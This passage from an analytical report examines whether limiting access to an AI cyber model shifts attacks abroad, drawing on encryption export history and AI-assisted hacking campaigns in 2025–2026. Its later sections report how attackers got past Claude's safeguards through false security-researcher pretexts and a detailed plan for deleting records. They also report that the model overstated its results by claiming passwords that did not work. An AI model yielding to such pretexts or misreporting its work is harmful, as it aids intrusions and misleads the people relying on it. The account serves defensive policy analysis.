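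The National Research Council's committee identified two purposes for the export limits. Officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, because it would stop American intelligence agencies from reading foreign communications. They also wanted to examine and influence commercial products, which they could do whenever a company applied for a licence. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) focused more on terrorists and drug smugglers who might hide their messages.

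In 2026 Anthropic and the government restricted Mythos because foreigners might use it in attacks. The encryption rules were instead meant to keep foreigners' communications readable, so weaker protection abroad was the policy's aim rather than a side effect.

As an exception to its export limits, the US usually licensed strong encryption for banks of any nationality and for American companies' foreign subsidiaries, but usually not for other foreign businesses, such as a French retailer.

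### What a 40-bit limit means

A key is a string of ones and zeros, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The table shows how long a machine that tests a billion keys a second would take to try every possible key. On average, it would find the right key about halfway through.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
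| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years |

A billion of these machines working together would still need about 11 trillion years to find a 128-bit key, so an attacker has to look for another way in, such as a programming mistake or a stolen password.

A 40-bit key was already too short in 1995, when computers were much slower. In July that year the programmer Hal Finney published a recording of an encrypted Netscape connection and challenged readers to break it. In August, Damien Doligez, a doctoral student at the French research institute Inria, announced that he had found the key. *SSL challenge -- broken* records that the search ran for eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, and covered a little more than half of the possible keys. That is roughly 800,000 keys a second. Another group had found the key about two hours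 earlier, and later that month volunteers broke a second recording in less than 32 hours.

Arthur reported in *Net's pounds 30bn secret is revealed* that Barclays used this encryption for a British shopping site with eight major retailers.

Still, breaking the encryption did not make theft profitable. Each connection had its own key, so a thief had to repeat the work for every customer. Netscape estimated the cost at $10,000 per connection. Another student later did it for $584, still a lot to pay for one credit card number, though an intelligence agency might have paid that much for a valuable message.

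Longer keys did not always protect Americans. In September 1995, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner showed that Netscape's browser, including the 128-bit version, generated its keys so predictably that one workstation could find them within hours.

### Foreign substitutes

People abroad could get encryption stronger than 40 bits. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2015) writes in *Attack of the week* that they could easily get around Netscape's checks on a user's location and download the American version. They could also use free encryption software written outside the United States. The American company RSA Security hired foreign developers to write its encryption, because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it.

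Foreign companies sold substitutes too. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University survey, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries eighteen months earlier. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the foreign products used strong encryption, and on average the foreign products were about as good as American ones.

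Some foreign companies strengthened the encryption of browsers exported from the US. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that sent a 40-bit browser's traffic with 128-bit encryption instead.

The export rules helped a German company, Brokat, compete with American firms in a business much larger than encryption. Brokat entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European market and enough American customers to justify an office in the United States. By then encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue.

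The survey is limited as evidence because it counted products rather than users, and because it was partly funded by Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned for looser export rules. Hoffman and colleagues also describe a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which found that American software still dominated world markets. Some foreign products were less secure than their labels suggested, and customers could not tell. A bank with its own security staff could find a good substitute, but many ordinary users probably kept the encryption that came with their browser.

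The 1996 study also found that the export rules may have harmed Americans by discouraging US companies from improving the security of their general-purpose software, since the companies could not sell the better version everywhere.

Substitutes appeared quickly because the mathematics was public and a small company could turn it into a product. Developing an AI model as strong as Mythos takes far more money and computing power, so most countries cannot respond in the same way.

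### Whether attackers turned to foreign users

Nobody appears to have measured whether the export rules led attackers to shift from American to foreign users. Hoffman and colleagues counted products, and the later research on weak encryption counted servers at risk, but neither compared attacks in different countries.

An eavesdropper could easily have distinguished users of 40-bit encryption from users of stronger encryption, because a browser and a website agree on the type of encryption before they start encrypting. But to exploit the weaker encryption, an attacker had to intercept the traffic and pay for the computing needed to break it. A thief could spend less by breaking into a shop's computer and copying thousands of card numbers, whatever encryption its customers used. The export limits are therefore unlikely to have displaced ordinary crime on a large scale.

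Weak encryption abroad made foreign communications easier to read for American agencies and for any other country's agency that could intercept them. This would have increased spying on foreigners even if no agency had given up an American target, so the increase would not have been displacement.

### Why the government relaxed the rules

In 1996 the National Research Council's committee recommended gradually relaxing the export limits. Companies and privacy groups then lobbied Congress, and members introduced bills to spread the strongest encryption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. At the end of 1998 the government allowed exports of 56-bit encryption worldwide, and of stronger encryption to banks, health organisations and online merchants in 46 countries.

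The larger change came in September 1999. The White House announced in *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999) that companies could export encryption of any key length to businesses and individuals after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States considered supporters of terrorism. The regulations followed on 14 January 2000 and still required a review of sales to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

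Officials continued to defend the controls despite the existence of foreign substitutes. The Bureau argued in its 2000 report that few countries could make highly sophisticated encryption and that most of those shared American interests. Hoffman and colleagues had found products from 35 countries, including Russia and Iran, but did not show that the Russian and Iranian products were sophisticated. President Clinton had determined in 1996 that encryption exports could harm national security even when comparable foreign products existed. This is plausible if many of the people an agency wants to watch never look for a substitute.

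When the Bureau explained the new policy, it cited the growth of foreign products and said the policy would keep American companies in the lead. The export limits lost support mainly because they hurt American business. Foreign customers' weaker security seems to have mattered less, although the 1998 changes were meant to protect their financial and medical data.

### The weak keys return

Both ends of an encrypted connection must use the same kind of encryption. An American shop that wanted to sell to a customer in Japan had to accept whatever encryption the customer's browser could use, so American servers supported both strong and export-grade encryption. After 2000 they no longer needed to support the export-grade kind, but many kept it so that old browsers would still work.

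*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) reported errors in how widely used software sets up encrypted connections. One of them became known as FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server could change the browser's opening request to ask for export-grade encryption. The server then sent a weak key, which browsers including Safari and Internet Explorer accepted because of a programming mistake.

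This key had 512 bits, the old export limit for the type of encryption that browsers and servers use to agree on a shared key. Breaking it means finding the two prime factors of a very large number, which is much faster than trying every possible key. Green reports that this took about 7.5 hours and $104 of rented computing. Many servers also kept the same weak key until someone restarted them, so an attacker who broke one key could read many customers' connections, while the 1995 attack had exposed only one connection at a time.

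Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues then described Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing on keys, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. Logjam exploited a mistake in the design of the connection, so even correctly written browsers were vulnerable. After a week of preparatory computing, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. They had to repeat the preparation for each large prime number that servers used, but 92% of the vulnerable popular websites used one of two primes.

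Researchers at the University of Michigan scanned the internet to see how many servers still accepted export-grade encryption. The table combines figures from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), the Logjam paper, and Adrian's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016). A trusted server has a certificate, a digital proof of identity, that browsers accept.

| Weakness and date | Trusted servers | Million most popular sites |
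|---|---|---|
| FREAK, 3 March 2015 | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| FREAK, 10 March 2015 | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| FREAK, 25 March 2016 | 1.8% | Not given |
| Logjam, March 2015 | 3.4% | 8.4% |

Most of the trusted servers at risk from FREAK seem to have belonged to companies such as Akamai, which deliver web pages for many organisations. When these companies changed their settings, the share of trusted servers at risk fell by about 30 percentage points in a week. The share barely changed among the most popular sites, many of which run their own servers.

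The vulnerable sites included those of the White House, the tax authority and the NSA, as well as the page where people send tips to the FBI. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's site by showing visitors an altered version of it. They did not enter the agency's own systems, since Akamai ran the site. A week after the announcement, the sites of the US Senate, Brazil's presidency and South Africa's Standard Bank were still listed as vulnerable.

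In 2016 a third attack, DROWN, exploited an even older type of connection that also had an export mode. At first 22% of trusted servers were vulnerable, and almost four weeks later 16% still were. The scans behind these figures counted vulnerable servers and did not measure how often criminals or spies used the weaknesses.

Software makers were also partly responsible, because they had 15 years to remove the weak option and some added to the problem. The number that most of the Logjam-vulnerable sites relied on first appeared in Apache, a popular web server program, in 2005, five years after the government relaxed the rules. But without the rules there would have been no export-grade keys to leave in place. Adrian concludes that governments cannot assign encryption by nationality, because internet traffic constantly crosses borders and a server has no technical way to tell who is a US citizen.

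Any harm to the United States from restricting Mythos would most likely come through foreign software, since the restriction does not put a weak setting into American servers. If a manufacturer in a country without access misses a flaw that Mythos would have found, the flaw stays in the products that its American customers use. American organisations with access can search some of this software themselves, but they often cannot see its source code.

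### Export controls on hacking tools

Export rules can also stop people from reporting flaws across borders. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and technology with military uses. In 2013, its 41 members added controls on tools for "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) reports that Britain and France proposed the controls after repressive governments used Western surveillance products against dissidents.

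Security researchers use much of the same technology. They often send a software maker a program that exploits a flaw, to convince it that the flaw is serious. When the United States proposed its own version of the rule in 2015, officials said that sending an exploit abroad, or even showing it to a foreign national, might require a licence. Many security companies and researchers objected, and the Commerce Department withdrew the proposal.

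Japan had already put the controls into effect. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a contest there in which researchers demonstrate new ways to break into phones, the news site Threatpost reported. The company blamed the difficulty of getting import and export licences in real time, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*. The organiser went ahead with the contest and looked for another sponsor. This is a clear case of the rules discouraging research, but nobody seems to have counted the flaws that went unreported because of them.

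In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The American rules now contain the same exemption, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022). An American company that uses Mythos to find a flaw can therefore generally send the details to a software maker abroad, even if that maker cannot use the model. The American rules also let banks, insurers and hospitals in most countries receive the controlled tools without a licence, but keep limits on many foreign governments.

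## Attacks made with AI help: where they landed in 2025 and 2026

Attackers can exploit a country's weak defences only if they have tools that work there. By early 2026, even attackers of modest skill could use publicly available AI models to break into organisations in dozens of countries. The three best-documented campaigns all began before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so Mythos cannot have displaced them. But they do show how attackers choose victims, and what one attacker did after finding that a network was well defended.

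### Firewalls in more than 55 countries

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, took over more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), an investigation by Amazon's security staff, the attacker used common passwords rather than exploiting a flaw in the firewalls. An automated scan found firewalls with login pages open to the internet, and the attacker logged in where the owner required no second proof of identity.

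Amazon rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help write the tools and plan the attacks, on a scale that would previously have taken a much larger and more skilled team. Amazon's researchers found the plans, tools and victims' details on an unprotected server where the attacker kept them.

Inside the victims' networks, the attacker collected more passwords and went after backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before they lock files. The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated steps, and recorded in notes that victims had already patched some services and that one victim's main systems were "well-protected". AWS reports that when the attacker met defences like these, they looked for "softer targets" instead of persisting.

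Criminologists would expect an offender who needs no particular victim to move on to softer targets in this way. Moving on took almost no effort, because the scan had already found other firewalls around the world. But Amazon does not report whether the softer targets were in different countries from the well-defended ones. The attacker might also have tried the softer targets anyway, in which case the good defences elsewhere did not make them worse off.

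Clusters of compromised firewalls appeared in South Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, West Africa, Southeast Asia and Northern Europe, among other regions. Most of these regions are made up largely of developing countries, which fits the idea that weaker defences attract attacks. However, Amazon did not publish counts by region or estimate how many FortiGate firewalls each region has. Some clusters seem to have each belonged to one company that manages networks for many clients, so one careless company could account for a whole cluster.

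Mythos would not have helped much against this attacker, because the victims' problem was weak passwords. A second login step would have kept the attacker out, and any organisation can add one without access to a restricted model.

### Nine Mexican government bodies

From late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, attackers used AI models to break into nine Mexican government bodies and steal millions of citizens' records, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026). Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) attributes the whole campaign to one person. The reported victims include the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility.

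The evidence comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli startup that found the attacker's long conversations with Claude openly available online. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) notes that Gambit published its findings alongside news of $61 million in funding, so the company had a reason to want attention. Two of the supposed victims also dispute the findings. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the government of Jalisco said the attack had reached only federal networks. Anthropic investigated, stopped the activity and banned the accounts, which confirms that its model was misused.

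This attacker was partly selective about targets. They wrote prompts in Spanish and aimed to collect the identities of as many Mexican government employees as possible. But they also asked Claude which other agencies might hold such data, which a Gambit executive thinks suggests that some of the intrusions were opportunistic. Better defences at the tax authority might therefore have pushed the attacker towards another Mexican agency. Improving American defences would probably have made no difference, because US agencies do not hold the records the attacker wanted.

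Unlike the firewall campaign, this one relied on software flaws. Gambit found that the attacker had exploited at least 20. Some may have been in programs that only the Mexican government runs, and no American company would have fixed those. Mexico was not among the countries the Financial Times later listed as having access to Mythos.

### Targets that a state selected

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Human operators chose every target and approved the main steps, such as when to start exploiting a flaw and which data to take. Claude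 did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic published no technical traces that outsiders could look for on their own networks, and according to Check Point Research, this led independent researchers to dispute its account. The later Mexican case left a much fuller record of a similar method, which makes Anthropic's account easier to believe.

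AI could have opposite effects on these two kinds of attacker. The firewall criminal used it to try many more victims and gave up quickly on each difficult one. A spy service with a fixed list of targets could use the labour it saves to keep working on the difficult ones, which would give it even less reason to switch countries.

### Cases after April 2026

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 177 attacks with reported or suspected AI help between January and 17 November 2026, compared with 80 in all of 2025. AI carried out part of the attack itself in 79 of the 2026 cases, up from 13 the year before. By its own account, the tracker counts published reports, so its totals depend on which attacks people noticed and wrote up. For 201 of the 289 attacks it has listed since 2023, it identifies only one independent publisher.

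Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports on another campaign, which the security company Hunt.io discovered in June.

| Attackers | Where the targets were | How the attackers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Mostly Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with some in the Middle East, Asia and North Africa | Mainly for links to Ukraine and to drone technology |
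| Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | A French retail chain, an airline, an energy company and others | By which passwords and access keys they could find |
| Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha | About 50 organisations in China and abroad | Partly by scanning for exposed systems |
| French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | For their politics |
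| Chinese attackers whom Hunt.io found | Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, and financial firms in Europe, Australia and Asia | Mainly government, defence-related and financial organisations |

The Hunt.io case does not establish displacement. The attackers stole data in Thailand and Afghanistan but had only scouted possible targets in the United States. American networks may have been too hard to enter, but scouting normally comes first, so the attackers may just have been at an earlier stage there. Chinese spies would also have had their own reasons to attack Taiwan, regardless of American defences.

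The Changsha group looked for weaknesses in government networks across the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, but Anthropic found that its members did hands-on work only against victims in China. They may have preferred familiar targets, since at least two of them were students at a Chinese university who knew Chinese systems and could read what they stole. This is a simpler explanation than the theory that attackers prefer places without Mythos, though the case would also fit that theory because Anthropic excludes Chinese companies from Mythos.

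The Russian-speaking spies kept targeting Ukrainian officials and drone makers but changed how they reached them. They broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority with no obvious connection to the war.

More cases came to light in the autumn. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры посадили ИИ за терминал* ("Hackers put AI at the terminal"), reports that at least nine groups were using AI against Russian organisations, though people still chose the victims. Paganini (2026), in *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI*, found that old systems and weak security remained decisive in the three attacks. Organisations in Japan were among those that gained access to Mythos in June, so equipping a few organisations does not protect the rest of a country. In November, Acronis'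 *BOSSAI* described one operator who used twelve AI agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. The same month, Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, reported that Chinese-speaking attackers had got into systems or obtained data at 10 of the at least 19 organisations they targeted.

These victims come from rich and poor countries, and from American allies and rivals. But the cases are not a representative sample of all attacks. Amazon, Gambit and Hunt.io each found servers or files that careless attackers had left exposed, while Anthropic can see only attackers who use Claude. More careful attackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines could easily escape notice, and nobody knows whether they target the same countries.

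### What the attack totals for 2026 can show

Individual cases cannot show whether a country's share of attacks has changed, so we look next at totals. Stevenson (2026) collects several in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, written for the news magazine Newsweek.

| Measure and source | Period in 2026 | Figure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations that ransomware gangs named on leak sites (Travelers) | January to September | 7,561 | About +40% |
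| Ransomware attacks (Forescout) | January to June | 4,544 | +25% |
| Attempted attacks per organisation per week (Check Point) | October | 2,550 | +32% |
| Breach reports that US authorities published (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse) | January to June | 5,429 | −16% |
| Separate breaches behind those reports (same source) | January to June | 1,969 | About −10% |

Ransomware increased while American breach reports fell, but these figures do not show that criminals were leaving the United States. The ransomware totals include American victims without counting them separately. The figures cover six months, more than half of which had passed before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Only 21 American states publish the breach reports they receive, and one incident can affect far more organisations than the reports show. When attackers broke into Canvas, a teaching platform that serves more than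 8,000 institutions, the breach appeared in just 15 filings.

Check Point's figure includes many automated scans that never led to a break-in. CISA added 246 vulnerabilities to its catalogue of exploited flaws in the first nine months of 2026, one more than in all of 2025, but the catalogue does not show where the victims were.

Ransomware figures by country would be more useful, but leak sites distort them. A gang usually names a victim only if the victim refuses to pay. Suppose gangs attack 100 organisations a month in country A, where 20% pay, and 100 in country B, where 60% pay. Leak sites would list 80 victims in A and 40 in B. If the share that pays in B fell to 40%, the number listed there would rise to 60. Attacks on B would appear to have increased by 50%, although their number had not changed.

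Differences in reporting rules and detection also distort the number of recorded attacks. A country that begins to require hospitals to report attacks will record more of them, and so will one whose companies buy better detection software. Countries with no such rules and few security companies record few attacks, so an increase there could go unnoticed, even though these are often the countries where displacement would do the most harm.

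A careful study would use monthly figures from one source and compare each country with its own trend before April 2026. It would count break-ins through software flaws separately from those through stolen passwords, because Mythos directly affects only break-ins through flaws. Even then, a small effect would be hard to detect. The generous estimate given earlier for the US-only release of Mythos 5 was 14 extra break-ins abroad in 102 days. At the rate Travelers recorded, leak sites list about 2,800 organisations in that time, so the extra victims would add half a percent to a total that was growing by 40% a year.

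AI makes displacement even harder to detect because it makes attacks easier in every country. There are good reasons to expect attacks to grow faster where defences are weak, even if no attacker switches to targets in another country, so a change in countries' shares of attacks is not enough to show displacement.

### Victims who were once not worth the effort

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes what it calls trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Many have escaped serious attacks anyway, because skilled attackers were scarce and had better things to do. An organisation that has never suffered an attack sees little reason to spend more on security, so its defences stay weak.

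Murphy and Stone argue that AI removes this accidental protection in three ways. It takes over work that skilled people used to do during an attack. It lets people with little training launch attacks. And it may hide the habits, such as working hours and favourite tools, that investigators use to identify attackers, so more people would risk an attack. They also expect faster attacks on organisations that install patches late.

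Some of the evidence from 2026 supports them. The firewall campaign had the scale of a large team's work, although one person of modest skill may have run it. The AI services let the attacker try far more organisations, but did not get the attacker through good defences.

Murphy and Stone predict growth rather than displacement, and their argument suggests that displacement could become less important. Displacement depends on attackers having limited time. A gang that can manage 20 attacks a month might make 12 in country A and 8 in country B. If A becomes too difficult, the gang can make all 20 in B. But if AI lets the gang attack every profitable target, and each country has 200, B suffers 200 attacks whether or not A improves its defences, so A's better security doesn't cause the increase.

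Real gangs still need people to negotiate with victims and launder the money, and the firewall attacker got more out of time spent on easy victims than on hard ones. As long as some steps need people, protecting one group of targets can still send attackers to another.

One objection to the paper's forecast is that gangs may hold back because too much damage would provoke governments into hunting them down. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers cannot predict the damage. The gang behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said it had not meant to cause shortages.

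A stronger objection is that defenders also have AI, which can help them write fixes, review code and list the systems they own. Murphy and Stone accept this and expect defenders to gain a good deal in the long run. But they doubt that trailing-edge organisations will gain quickly, because every company's network is different and someone has to fit the new tools to it. Equifax, an American credit agency, left one old system unpatched for about five months in 2017, and attackers took records on some 148 million people. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and an inventory of systems, which could have prevented the breach.

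Organisations in wealthy countries can have weak defences too, as Equifax shows. In a British government survey that the paper cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor login. A wealthy ally with early access to Mythos still has many organisations that a moderately skilled criminal could break into.

*Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the American think tank CSIS, predicts something close to displacement. Criminals seeking very large ransoms prefer rich companies. If the biggest American companies have the best AI defences and foreign ones do not, these attacks may spread abroad, while small businesses suffer most inside the United States. On this view, the most likely foreign victims are large companies that can pay, such as a European manufacturer without access to those defences. Poorer countries would have more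 to fear from the cheap mass attacks that Murphy and Stone describe. The article is a forecast and gives no count of attacks that have moved.

### When attackers get tools as good as Mythos Preview

Restricted access gives defenders a head start until attackers can use a comparable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a level similar to Mythos Preview's, and Anthropic's widely available Opus 5.5 later did too. But attackers can normally use these models only with safeguards, so criminals do not gain Mythos Preview's abilities as soon as a rival model matches it in a laboratory.

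Safeguards partly determine how long the gap lasts. The Chinese group in 2025 got past Claude's by posing as employees of security companies. The attacker in Mexico claimed to be looking for flaws for a reward. Claude objected to deleting records of the activity, but the attacker overcame the objection by supplying a detailed plan instead of arguing. Both cases involved older models, and Anthropic has since strengthened its safeguards.

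Attackers can also steal access. Affiliates of ShinyHunters used their victims' AI accounts to run some of their attacks. Another Russian-speaking criminal, who used to break into hotel booking platforms, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, none of which worked, according to Anthropic. Surnow mentions reports of unauthorised use of Mythos, but Anthropic found no malicious use of Mythos or Fable in the cyber operations it investigated up to August 2026. Those attackers used Anthropic's weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

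Open-weight models would end the head start most completely, since no company can ban a user who runs the model on a private computer. It is unclear whether any of them has reached Mythos Preview's level, or when. The task that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 completed after the June export order was too easy to settle this, since Anthropic's small Haiku model completed it too. Surnow names Chinese models as a threat but gives no date. The period in which Anthropic forecast comparable models has only just begun and runs to June 2027.

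Software that lets a model carry out attacks automatically has spread faster than the strongest models. In November 2025 Anthropic presented the Chinese group's system as the first of its kind. By September 2026 Anthropic had seen the same approach used by every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and anyone could download programs that did much of what the Chinese group's system did. The attackers in Zorz's report used one called Cairn. When a stronger open-weight model appears, many attackers will only need to connect it to tools they already have.

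Displacement caused by Mythos may be more likely after its users' head start than during it. In 2026 many attackers got in with weak passwords and stolen keys. Mythos helps its users find software flaws but does little to prevent these attacks, so it gave such attackers little reason to go elsewhere. Once criminals can search for new flaws with a comparable model, they will find fewer in systems that Mythos has checked and more in private systems that nobody has checked. Organisations that could not get Mythos in time would then be easier targets.

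## The euro area and other allies: responses to unequal access

In the spring of 2026, large American banks searched their own systems with Mythos while banks in the euro area could not. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest euro area banks, could not give them access, but it pressed them to repair their systems faster while the EU negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### From complaint to deadline

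In early May, ECB president Christine Lagarde said the bank was studying defences against attacks made with Mythos but was at a disadvantage because it did not have the model. Euro area finance ministers demanded access. On 4 May Valdis Dombrovskis, a European commissioner, confirmed the EU was talking to Anthropic about testing companies and banks for the flaws that Mythos finds. By mid-May Spanish officials indicated that the talks had stalled, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*.

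Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, told banks in an interview on 13 May that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that also reported Lagarde's remark. He wanted banks and their contractors to fix even minor flaws quickly instead of leaving them for a later update. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* points out that minor flaws have become more dangerous because Mythos can combine several into a serious attack.

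The ECB then called banks to a meeting in late May. It planned to ask American banks that had Mythos to share what they had learned with European ones. Reuters had reported that the American banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses the model had found.

On 7 July, Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, gave banks until 31 October to submit a plan for withstanding AI-enabled cyberattacks. Her letter to their chief executives, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), went to the 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI powered cyber threats* (2026). These banks include the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). JPMorganChase had been using Mythos since April, but its European unit faced the same deadline as rivals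 that had never had the model.

Buch wanted the banks to install patches faster, watch their networks more closely and check the outside companies that run parts of their systems. In the longer term, they were to replace software that its makers no longer support. They also had to address weaknesses supervisors had already found, some in a 2024 stress test. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its yearly questionnaire on IT risks from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to some inspections.

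### A warning about money leaving

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that looks for threats to the whole financial system, published a warning on the same day. The ESRB had raised its rating of cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) calls for timely access to new models for the EU and its member states. The board objected to access for selected countries only, because this would fragment the EU's single market in finance. The list of countries that the Financial Times obtained in June included only seven of the EU's 27 members. Attackers can move between victims especially easily inside the euro area, where countries share a currency and a payment system. If German banks had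 the model and Portuguese banks did not, a gang could switch from German to Portuguese banks more easily than from American to European ones.

The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes three hypothetical scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

- Criminals get strong AI models and attack small banks, investment firms and cryptocurrency companies, which have weak defences and money that is easy to steal. Customers of small banks move their savings to large ones, and some money leaves the EU.
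- A few powerful states keep the best models to themselves. Within three months their spies have settled into most large EU banks and financial authorities.
- A hostile state disrupts payment and settlement systems while spreading false information. It also leaks the model, so that criminals and activists join in.

Canepa's Reuters article *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* summarised the danger as runs on "companies or countries perceived as less secure". The ESRB itself put it more mildly, saying that repeated disruptions could lead people to move money to places they consider safer, such as other countries.

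In such a run, customers would move their deposits based on what they believe about a country's defences. A bank could lose deposits just because a similar bank had been attacked. Public complaints about lack of access therefore carry a risk, because both depositors and criminals can learn from them which banks lack the model.

Neither Buch nor the ESRB gave figures for attacks on European banks since April, so their documents are evidence only of what officials feared. The first scenario is the only one in which criminals choose victims for their weakness, and the ESRB does not suggest that those criminals have stopped targeting American banks.

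### What the EU got, and when

OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to offer access. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's talks with the EU, offered the European Commission access to its new model and said the company had begun contacting member states, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A week earlier, Anthropic had declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

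Anthropic made its own offer after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was to be the first EU agency to get Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Some of the later delay occurred because the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. The negotiators also had to settle how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

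They had not finished when the US export order arrived on 12 June. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the order cut ENISA off. But according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, an ENISA official had confirmed in early June that the agency did not yet have active access. ENISA therefore seems to have lost an offer of access rather than a tool it was using.

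On 10 September, 156 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. ENISA was still one version behind on Mythos, because Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without including the agency, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

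ENISA's access gives banks little direct help, because the tests can show what attackers may soon be able to do but don't find the flaws in a bank's private code. BDM links these tests to the EU's AI Act, under which regulators can examine models that may pose large-scale risks.

The first financial companies in the euro area to be offered Mythos were ones that many banks depend on. Euroclear, a Belgian company that settles trades in shares and bonds, confirmed in early June that it was getting the model. The Belgian newspaper De Tijd reported the same of the payments network Swift, according to Nieuws.nl's *Euroclear krijgt toegang tot AI-model Mythos van Anthropic* (2026). This order was sensible because a repair at either company protects banks in many countries, including those without the model. Euro area banks still had no access on 7 July, when Canepa wrote about Buch's letter.

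| Date in 2026 | EU bodies | Euro area financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | No access to Mythos | No access to Mythos |
| Early June | Anthropic offers ENISA Mythos | Euroclear confirms that it is getting Mythos |
| 12 June | US order interrupts ENISA's plans | US order bars foreigners from Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | EU has OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Banks still without Mythos |
| 21 August | No change | Businesses on Enterprise plans can have Mythos 5 scan their code |
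| 10 September | ENISA has Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra | No change |
| 6 October | No change | Banks can apply to use Mythos directly |

A euro area bank could therefore apply for direct access about six months after JPMorganChase got it. It is unclear how many of these banks have applied, how many Anthropic has approved, or how many use OpenAI's restricted models.

### Britain, Japan and the Five Eyes

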